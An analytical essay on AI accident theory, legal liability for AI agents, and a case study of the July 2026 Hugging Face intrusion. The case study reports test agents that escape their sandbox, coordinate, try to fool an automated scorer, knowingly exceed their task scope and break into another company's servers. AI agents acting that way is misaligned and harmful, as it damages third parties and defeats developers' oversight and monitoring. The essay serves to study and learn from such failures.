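In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) apply normal accident theory to AI. They argue that adding AI components to a system, or giving them broader roles, makes the system harder for its operators to understand and so makes normal accidents more likely. They recommend examining the properties of the whole system before anything goes wrong instead of looking for a root cause afterwards. They also warn that a tool for explaining AI failures can add to the confusion when it is wrong, as two disagreeing pressure gauges did at Three Mile Island.

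The PocketOS deletion fits the theory well. The stray token created a complex interaction, because it connected a test environment to a live database without anyone at PocketOS knowing. The system was also tightly coupled, because the deletion happened instantly and without confirmation. Railway loosened that coupling by adding a delay.

Perrow's critics reply that some organisations run hazardous systems for decades with very few serious accidents. Researchers who study these high-reliability organisations, such as the crews of aircraft carriers, credit constant training, backup equipment, a culture of reporting problems, and front-line staff who can act on their own judgment. Williams and Yampolskiy describe one attempt to reconcile the two sides, which holds that reliability decays because a good record makes people complacent. Practice drifts from written procedure, and a sudden demand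 then exposes the gap. Uber's self-driving unit arguably drifted in this way before the Tempe crash.

The research on high-reliability organisations also gives reason to doubt that AI will become safer through lessons from accidents, as cars did. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, these organisations allow only limited learning by trial and error. An aircraft carrier's crew practises in simulations and studies near misses because collisions are too harmful a way to learn.

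A comparison with an industrial plant therefore captures some things that a car comparison misses. It draws attention to how equipment, procedures and management interact, allows for rare, very large accidents, and suggests inspection before anything has gone wrong. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that the United States set up an independent nuclear regulator without waiting for a reactor to melt down. In fact, the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, nine years after fuel partly melted in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. But an earlier agency, which also promoted nuclear power, had been licensing reactors since the 1950s, so the main point still holds that regulation came before the accident.

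Both comparisons leave out that agents tend to look for ways around a new safeguard. A plant also operates at a single site, while copies of one flawed model can work for thousands of companies at once.

### AI as normal technology

The most thorough case for learning from accidents is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so because people and organisations adapt slowly. They expect the same of AI even if the models improve quickly.

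Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They think market pressure will often be enough and safety regulation should fill the gaps. They cite driverless cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They are probably right that safety contributed to success here, but a handful of companies is a small sample, and crashes on public streets are unusually easy to blame on the right firm. They acknowledge that social media went differently because its harms are so hard to attribute. Agents may fall somewhere in between. Investigators can use a log to identify the company behind a break-in, but GovAI still lists more reliable attribution of agents among the things the law needs to require.

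To control AI systems, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from ordinary engineering, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs, minimal permissions and reversible actions, over trusting a model's training or having a person approve every action. They expect that people would end up approving actions without checking them. The PocketOS deletion supports their view, since simple limits of this kind could have prevented it.

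They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They argue that a system has to perform reliably on less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. A robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would fail at that stage, and its makers would redesign it. Because they think risks are so hard to predict before deployment, they want policy to centre on resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit harm and recover from it. That includes reporting harmful events, protecting whistleblowers and improving the defences of computer systems.

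Events in 2026 gave these views mixed support. The essay attributes the risks of AI mainly to deployment, but the Australian break-in, the visa applications and the Hugging Face intrusion all involved models that companies were still training or testing. Nobody had yet decided to trust those models with anything important, so the gradual process of earning trust could not filter them out. But the receiving systems stopped some of the mistakes, much like the resilience the essay recommends. The State Department processed none of the visa applications, and a spam filter caught the false murder tip.

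A more basic objection is that a model might behave well on unimportant tasks and badly on important ones. Good conduct in a low-stakes trial is then weak evidence, particularly if the model has learned in training what a trial looks like. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, though an important one. They reply that AI also helps people detect it, that developers can examine a model's internals, and that defences outside the model remain if detection fails. This is reasonable as a research programme but weaker as an assurance, because it depends on detection keeping up with models that are improving quickly, and Cotra's doubts about alignment tests suggest that it may not have kept up.

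Both sides could accept most of this and still disagree about whether the first serious failure could be too large to recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge ways it might be. They exclude military AI from their analysis. They also accept that a company whose agent controlled almost every consumer device might "take down civilization with it", and the company's later bankruptcy would not undo that harm. They propose preventing such concentration of power. They also consider an agent that escapes from a minor company and copies itself, which they class as speculative misalignment.

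Others think that failures of very capable AI differ in kind from those of ordinary software. Williams and Yampolskiy quote an earlier paper's claim that safety failures in today's narrow systems matter about as much as other cybersecurity failures, but that the situation is "fundamentally different" for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks). The reasoning is that a company can recover from a stolen database, but a single failure could be irreversible if the system can outmanoeuvre everyone who might stop it.

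Whether society can learn enough from accidents depends heavily on how likely it is to recover from each one. Suppose it needs *n* serious accidents before it has learned enough to prevent more, and each has a chance *r* of being one from which it can't recover. If the accidents are independent, the chance of recovering from all of them is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 100 accidents, that chance is 99% if *r* is one in 10,000, but 37% if *r* is one in 100.

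For car crashes, *r* is effectively zero, which is why a country could learn from millions of them. For agents, nobody knows the value of *r*. It will rise as people give more capable agents wider access, and fall as they build better defences and backups. Counting past accidents can't reveal it, because anyone still around to count them has recovered from all of them.

Incident reporting and stronger computer security make sense whatever the value of *r*, but the case for making powerful models freely available depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour free availability because it avoids dependence on a few companies. They admit that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change policy.

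The claim that AI will become safe the way cars did is therefore most believable for an agent whose worst plausible accident is as recoverable as the one at PocketOS. It is much less believable for an agent that can access a hospital network or the systems that train its successor, even if both agents run on the same model.

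## Choosing a legal comparison

When the victim of an AI accident sues, a judge has to decide who pays without waiting for researchers to find out why the model behaved as it did. The judge uses categories that lawmakers and earlier courts developed for other things, such as products, employees and animals. The choice of category often determines the outcome, so there is good reason to establish the facts about decisions, control and goals first.

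### One accident in five categories

Suppose a research firm uses an AI agent that another company developed. An employee of the firm asks the agent for public statistics on medicine spending. A government agency's website blocks access to some of the figures, and the agent uses a flaw in the site to open files that aren't public. Nobody at the firm or the developer asked the agent to do that. The agency spends $200,000 to find out what the agent opened and repair the site, and it wants the money back. The Medicare break-in was similar, except that OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user.

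| The break-in as | Who pays | What the agency must prove | What the agent's autonomy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless use of a tool | Whoever was careless | A lack of reasonable care that led to a foreseeable kind of harm | The carelessness lies in letting the agent run, not in operating it badly |
| Defective product | The manufacturer | A defect that caused a kind of damage the law covers | The defect is harder to find, because nothing broke |
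| Act of an employee | The employer | A wrong that the employee committed while doing the job | Very little, because employees also choose their own steps |
| Act of an animal | The keeper | The harm and, for a tame animal, that the keeper knew it was dangerous | Nothing, because all animals act on their own |
| Act of an independent person | The agent itself | The agent's own wrongdoing, including any intent the law requires | Everything, because autonomy is the reason for using this category |

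An American court would probably start with negligence, the legal term for carelessness. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents, gives the example of a café owner who leaves a cellar hatch open and a customer who falls in. The employee who typed an ordinary request was not careless in this way. The research firm might have been, if it knew that the agent tended to work around blocks and still gave it unrestricted access to the web. The developer might also have been, if it skipped a test that would have revealed the tendency.

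The agency could still struggle to show what reasonable care would have been, because the industry has few settled safety practices. It probably couldn't avoid the problem by asking for strict liability, which makes a party pay even if it took reasonable care. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026), the law professor Ryan Calo said US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful. Another law professor, Anat Lior, pointed out that courts don't always need to look inside the system. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. A court could arguably do the same when an agent exploits a security flaw, although many of the limits that agents overstep are less clearly marked.

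If the agent is a defective product, the agency's claim is against the developer. American courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness and considering whether a safer design was available. This test suits AI agents fairly well, because a design can fail it without any part breaking. The agency could argue that an agent designed to stop at access blocks would have been almost as useful. But product liability mainly covers injuries and property damage, and the agency has lost only money.

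Employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. English judges have long distinguished a driver who takes a detour while on his employer's business from one who goes off on "a frolic of his own". The break-in was a detour, because the agent was still trying to get the statistics. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, companies could escape liability for mistakes by replacing their staff with AI.

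One weakness of the employee comparison is that people also hire independent contractors, and a customer who leaves a builder to choose the methods usually isn't liable for the builder's wrongs. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes using the control test, which distinguishes employees from contractors, for cases where a user and an agent plan the work together. It classes "autonomous drift", which the break-in resembles, as a separate type. If a court applied the test to the break-in anyway, the more freedom the research firm had given the agent, the less likely the firm would be to be held liable. That makes some sense when the contractor is a builder, who can pay for the harm, but none when it is an agent, which can't.

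The keeper of a tiger pays for any injury it causes, however strong the cage was. The keeper of a dog was traditionally liable without fault only if he knew the dog was dangerous, though many American states have since made owners strictly liable for bites. An old rule about cattle is closer to the break-in. A farmer whose cows wandered into a neighbour's field had to pay for the damage even if he had taken care to keep them in. The main attraction of these rules for AI is that none requires proof of what the animal intended, but a judge would have to stretch them to cover a computer system.

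Treating the agent as an independent person is the least promising option for the agency, because the agent has no money. Lawmakers could require it to hold funds or insurance, but a person or company would have to provide them. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling agents. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they have acted through human officeholders whom a court can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent, by contrast, acts itself but has no legal status, and sometimes nobody can identify a responsible human behind it.

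Some lawyers want to apply parts of this category to agents without making agents legal persons. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to design agents that obey human laws. Neither proposal requires victims to collect compensation from the agent itself.

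### Risky agents without intentions

The law professors Ayres and Balkin combine several of these categories in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They start from the premise that much of the law makes liability depend on what someone intended, while today's AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. A company that replaced a person with a program might therefore escape liability for the same harm.

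They offer two remedies, both with precedents in human cases. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. American law already treats people who are substantially certain that an act will cause harm as if they had wanted the harm. Alternatively, a court can compare the conduct of the people behind the program with an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of what anyone intended. Where the law would hold a human to a higher standard, as it does a trustee, the same standard should apply when a program does the work.

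Liability always falls on people or their companies, and Ayres and Balkin describe three ways to hold them liable. A company that uses an agent is like an employer or other principal, so it is responsible for what the agent does on its behalf. Those who design or train the agent carelessly are like the makers of a defective product. A company that hosts an agent for others must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. In the statistics case, the agency could therefore claim against both the research firm and the developer, and neither could argue in its defense that it hadn't known what the agent was doing.

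Objective standards are much easier to apply than tests of intention. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law still considers intentions largely to protect human liberty. People who might be punished for an innocent mistake will avoid useful and lawful activities, and may keep quiet when they have something worth saying. These concerns don't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

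The proposal is better suited to compensation than to punishment. The argument for it is convincing when the only consequence is that a company pays for damage, but weaker in a criminal case, where an engineer could go to prison for a step that a program chose. The engineer does have liberty to protect, and fear of prosecution could deter useful work.

It also avoids having to settle a dispute about AI minds. Someone who thinks that agents have goals can accept the proposal, because goal-directed behaviour makes the harm more foreseeable and so strengthens the case against the people who released the agent. How broadly to define "foreseeable" is uncertain, because a break-in like this one is foreseeable in general but not in detail.

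### Dogs, foxes and wolves

In a proposal from Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain divide the animal category by how dangerous an agent is and how "domesticated" it is, meaning whether it responds to a person or organisation that can answer for it. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) traces the idea to medieval England, where people kept most dogs freely, regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and set out to eliminate wolves.

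| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian, such as an airline's chatbot that wrongly offers a discount | Fox, such as a stray agent that spread rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull, such as a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf, such as an ownerless agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

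In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock explains that how dangerous an agent is depends partly on what it can access. Access to money, for example, makes an agent much more dangerous. The agent in the statistics case belongs to someone, so it is comparable to a Pomeranian or a pit bull, depending on what it can access.

The "wolf" category is more troublesome because every AI agent, unlike a wolf, starts with a developer and someone who runs it. Farrar describes OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, although it is now public knowledge whose agents they were. They were more like escaped dogs, which still have owners. If courts treated every escaped agent as a wolf, the companies that lost the most control over their agents would have the best defence.

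Weinstock's reply applies to future cases, though not to that one. He expects agents to delegate work through thousands of layers of other agents, until no court can trace the harm to anyone. Other agents may keep running after their owners have forgotten them, like stray dogs. He suggests that lawmakers might eventually allow ownerless agents to sue and be sued, as they allow corporations to. That would bring back the problem that an agent may have no money to pay damages.

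His more practical suggestion is a digital collar. A bank's website could turn away any agent that didn't identify its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a similar US House bill, under which the government's standards institute, NIST, would write standards for identifying who is behind an agent. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Collars should help trace honest users, but an agent that enters through a security flaw bypasses the check for one.

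Medieval law tried to prevent harm as well as decide who would pay for it. The Charter of the Forest of 1217 regulated the cutting of three claws from a dog's forefoot to stop it chasing the king's deer. The equivalent for an AI agent is to remove one of its permissions before it does any damage.

### Grading agents by autonomy

Interface instead borrows from the law on driverless cars. Under British laws of 2018 and 2024, a person in an approved car that is driving itself is largely protected from liability for how it drives. The developer or manufacturer is accountable for the driving, while an insurer pays victims promptly and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

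The brief proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, based on how wide the agent's functions are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and how much of the outside world the agent can reach. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user is mainly liable. Responsibility moves towards the developers as autonomy increases, and they bear more of it at level 5, where the agent works with minimal human involvement. The research firm's agent chose its own method on the open web, so it would probably be at level 4 or 5.

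This is a sensible way to avoid turning users into moral crumple zones. It could also encourage developers to build in approval steps and other controls, if those controls made an agent count as less autonomous and reduced the developer's liability. Interface suggests that only level 5 agents, and perhaps some at level 4, might be dangerous enough to justify strict liability.

However, the same grading could reward careless users. A firm that gave its agent unrestricted access would raise the agent's level and shift part of the liability to the developer. Interface recognises this risk and says users should remain responsible for choosing and overseeing agents. A deployer that sets the permissions without building anything also fits poorly into Interface's two groups, "developers" and "users".

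Driverless cars also differ from general-purpose agents in how they are approved. British passengers can rely on a self-driving car partly because a regulator must first approve it for a fairly limited kind of driving. Nobody approves general-purpose agents in the same way, and there is no agreed method for measuring an agent's level. When Interface published the brief in April 2025, the British scheme also had no record to judge, because no such cars were yet in use in Britain.

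### The intent problem

The law professor Paul Ohm thinks hacking law is poorly suited to AI agents. On 30 September 2026, he told the Senate subcommittee that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the accounts of what OpenAI's agents had done would make them read like a criminal indictment with a confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But OpenAI's agents weren't employees, and whether anyone broke the law may depend on that difference.

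The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. In the statistics case, they would have trouble with every possible defendant:

- The agent opened the files, but a court can't convict it because it isn't a legal person.
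- The employee is a person, but only asked for public statistics and didn't know what the agent was doing.
- The research firm and the developer are legal persons, but a company's intentions come from the people who act for it, and none of them intended the break-in.

People may still have been careless, and it would be fair to blame them for that. But to convict someone under a statute, a prosecutor must prove each of its conditions, and the CFAA requires more than carelessness. Courts are also reluctant to read criminal laws broadly, because people need to know in advance what is forbidden. So people can be to blame even when nobody is liable under a particular law. Unlike Matthias's responsibility gap, this gap is easy to close, because legislators can rewrite the statute.

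In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a part of the CFAA that covers people who recklessly cause damage. They argue that a company could be reckless if it switches off a powerful model's safeguards and leaves it connected to an outside network. But as they quote it, that part applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so recklessness about the damage isn't enough. Merely opening files may not count as damage either.

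The two precedents have a similar limitation. In 1991, a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further instructions from him. In a 2021 case against Porsche, a judge let a claim proceed over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car's systems. Both cases help a prosecutor because the damage was unplanned. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant to send its update, while nobody in the statistics case meant to enter anything.

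The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to have such an accident could say it hadn't known what its agents might do. Similarly, under an old rule about dogs, an owner who knows that his dog has bitten someone can't plead ignorance the next time. This is a strong argument that later accidents are negligent, but weaker proof of intent, because a company can know that agents sometimes break into websites without knowing that a particular agent is breaking into a particular site.

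The distinction looks odd when an agent runs many tasks. If an agent breaks in somewhere on one task in a million, a company that runs 10 million tasks can be more than 99.99% sure of at least one break-in. The comparison with cars suggests that the company hasn't intended the break-in. A large carmaker is practically certain that someone will die in one of its cars this year, but courts don't treat it as intending the death. They would need a good reason to treat an AI company differently, such as evidence that it knew of a particular target and let the agent continue.

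A civil claim under the CFAA has the same difficulty. The statute already lets victims sue, but only if somebody has violated it. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested amending the statute so that people could sue developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack. The amendment would also have to change the intent requirement, or most victims would be no better off.

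### The law in December 2026

The most important change in Europe, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, is days away. It covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Products already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original date of 9 December, which the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, still gives.

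ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money they lose. The directive also lets a court presume that a complex product is defective if a defect is likely and proving it would be excessively difficult. The directive would not help the government agency in the statistics case, because it compensates only human beings. It also may not cover an unreleased model that a company is still testing, and several of the accidents in 2026 involved such models.

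The EU had planned a second law to help victims whose claims depend on proving that somebody was at fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei argues for a new one. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split over the idea in October. A Green MEP said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to exempt AI from liability, but unlike an exploding charger, a break-in that gets the data usually isn't a malfunction.

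The US government prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build. But law professor Gabriel Weil fears that if an agent did something for which a person could be prosecuted, current law might hold nobody liable. If he is right, the policy relies on lawsuits that victims might lose. A June 2026 executive order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases of hacking with AI, but an order can't remove a statute's intent requirement.

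Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking, in both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.
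- The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the *AI LEAD Act* describes a bill that would apply product liability law to AI systems and let federal and state attorneys general sue, as well as victims.

In the statistics case, the Hawley-Murphy bill would focus on the developer's precautions, while Trahan's would make them irrelevant. All three were still proposals in October 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's position put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. Ohm's suggestion is narrower than Trahan's. He told the senators to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Under that rule, the agency in the statistics case would still have to prove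 negligence.

The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, because it enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. By early October, it had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the investigation reportedly concerns safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and cases where agents acted outside their test environments. To show that a practice was unfair, the FTC would have to prove a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. That could be hard to prove for a break-in that exposed no personal data. The FTC might more easily show deception if a company broke a public promise about safety, such as one of those that leading developers made at the White House in September.

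The FTC has changed direction. In late 2025, with Ferguson as chair, it cancelled its earlier order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, partly because the order burdened innovation. Ferguson still thinks it is too early for new laws and wants to use the existing ones first.

At the state level, California's AB 316 took effect in January 2026 (discussed in Rutherford, 2026, *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*). It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The research firm couldn't use that defense in California, but the agency would still have to prove negligence or some other basis for its claim.

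A lawsuit in California may show whether state hacking law applies to the companies. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face intrusion. Liu reports that the group is seeking a court order rather than money. The order would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

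Courts have so far been clearer about what AI systems write than about what they do. In 2024, Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check them. Schneier concludes that companies must answer for their agents. That is persuasive when a company makes a statement to its own customers, as Air Canada and Google did, but neither court had to decide who is responsible when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer.

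### When the company can't pay

All five categories can fail if the harm exceeds what the liable party can pay. A company worth $10 billion that causes $500 billion of damage will go bankrupt, and most victims will get very little, even if the court chose the right comparison.

The limit also gives companies less reason to spend money on preventing accidents. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of that accident from 1% to 0.5%. It would save society an average of 0.005 × $500 billion, or $2.5 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so the precaution saves it an average of only 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million a year. A company that considers only its own losses won't spend more than that, even though spending up to 50 times as much would be worthwhile for society. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because a company that is liable even without being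 negligent still can't pay more than it has.

Compulsory insurance, which Interface borrows from cars, would help with accidents of moderate size. Victims would have someone to collect from, and an insurer might refuse to cover an agent without spending limits, logs or backups. But motor insurance works because crashes are frequent enough for insurers to price the risk, and they rarely ruin an insurer. No insurer has comparable accident data for agents, and none could pay for a large enough disaster.

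Weil has proposed making companies pay for a possible disaster before it happens, through extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If one in 1,000 such accidents would cause $500 billion of damage, and the company could pay only $10 billion of it, the unpaid part averages $490 million per accident. A court could add roughly that amount to the damages for each smaller accident. The company would then have a reason to prevent the disaster while it still had money to lose. However, a judge would need some evidence for the one-in-1,000 figure, and nobody has any. The company would also pay no extra damages if the disaster came before any smaller accident.

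## Applying the checks to the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI, Hugging Face and a group of outside researchers all published detailed accounts of the intrusion at Hugging Face, so it is a good accident to try the checks on. The accounts agree on most of the events, but people still disagree about what kind of accident it was.

### What happened

OpenAI was using a set of 898 hacking exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each exercise, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on these exercises. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. By the end of the next day, some were communicating with each other and had reached the internet.

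Two of the outside researchers came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

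On 10 July, an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The agents entered the company's live systems the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran programs on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained a limited amount of internal data. The daily totals Hugging Face published add up to 17,613 actions, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

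Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out on 13 July, without knowing whose they were. It reported the intrusion to the police and announced it publicly on 16 July. Many of the experts Bailey (2026) consulted for *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* assumed a foreign government was responsible. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It realised on 20 July that the attackers were its own agents, and said so publicly the next day.

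Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the answers to the exercises, which early reports said they had been trying to steal. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise without solving it. But they had also read a published description of ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answer. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

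The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so they could have submitted what they had and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the effort did not improve their scores.

### The decisions that made it possible

The closest car comparison is probably a test car that gets through a gap in a test track's fence and hits a neighbour's house. The carmaker is to blame for the damage because it chose to run the test, switched off some of the car's safety features and was responsible for the fence. Each of those reasons has an equivalent in OpenAI's case.

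OpenAI ran the tests without several of the safeguards in its public products. Removing the filters that block hacking made sense, because the tests couldn't measure the hacking ability of a model that refused to hack. But this doesn't explain the absence of monitoring, since a monitor that only watches wouldn't have stopped an agent from attempting an exercise. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used them on most of its internal coding agents but not on these tests.

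The test environment also had a route out. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that could fetch it from the internet. The service had flaws that OpenAI didn't know about, and the agents used them to get out. Even without knowing about the flaws, OpenAI could have closed this route by supplying the software in advance and disconnecting the service.

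OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% can't be solved in the intended way. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 22% of the set but 93% of those that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved exercise was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy.

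Removing the hardest exercises would have made the test less useful, since a better model might solve some of them. OpenAI could instead have given agents credit for recognising an impossible exercise and stopping. It is now expanding training that rewards this.

Of these changes, disconnecting the service would have protected Hugging Face most reliably, because it would have worked however the agents behaved. But the decision to resume testing on 7 July is the hardest to defend, given what OpenAI's staff had already seen.

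### What staff could see and stop

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July problems |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
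| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new alert | Resumed the tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public announcement | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests |
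| 20 July | Evidence linking their agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running |

On 27 June, the staff on call could see much of what was happening and could have stopped it, just as the operator in the Tempe crash could have braked. They apparently didn't understand how serious it was. If blame falls only on them, they will have become a moral crumple zone, even though they were able to intervene. But OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to raise an alarm and who can stop a test, which suggests that the staff had little guidance on when to intervene.

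Nobody at OpenAI had effective control during the intrusion, because nobody there knew it was happening. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors after studying these agents. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the test.

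OpenAI did not end the attack on purpose. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face removed the remaining agents.

Some of the damage is hard to undo. Hugging Face could cancel the stolen login details, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had also copied some private data into a public dataset. Deleting the dataset wouldn't delete any copies other people had made.

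### A goal, pursued by mistake

The agents looked for a way out of their test environment, which the test car did not do, so this part of the comparison fails. The three tests for goal-directed behaviour show how large the difference is.

The attack served an objective, since the agents were trying to get a passing score. They were mistaken about the scorer, but that doesn't make the attack a malfunction, because they were still pursuing that score.

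The behaviour also depended on agents meeting an obstacle. Agents were more likely to join in if their exercise was harder and if they had longer to work on it. This pattern is too strong to be a coincidence, although it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Cotra, adds that a few agents with solvable exercises also took part.

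The remaining test is whether the behaviour recurs by other means, and OpenAI accidentally provided good evidence on this. On 5 and 6 July it closed the agents' known route to administrator control and wiped out their means of communication. New agents started on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July they had found other ways to communicate and to reach the internet. However, OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier channel was open, so the agents may have been repeating a habit rather than inventing a new plan. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

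Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and carried on. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A third hesitated until another agent sent it a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that message as permission.

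A few agents refused. One called the activity clearly unethical and left, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to do so. The agents' actions mostly matched their written reasoning.

The agents' cooperation is harder to fit into the three tests. Some ran experiments that were likely to end their own attempt at an exercise, so that others could learn from the result. We wouldn't expect that from an agent that cared only about its own score. Many of them thought they had little to lose because they believed the scorer would fail them anyway, but others gave up a real chance of passing. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents on shared tasks, and it thinks the habit spread to situations where nobody had asked them to cooperate.

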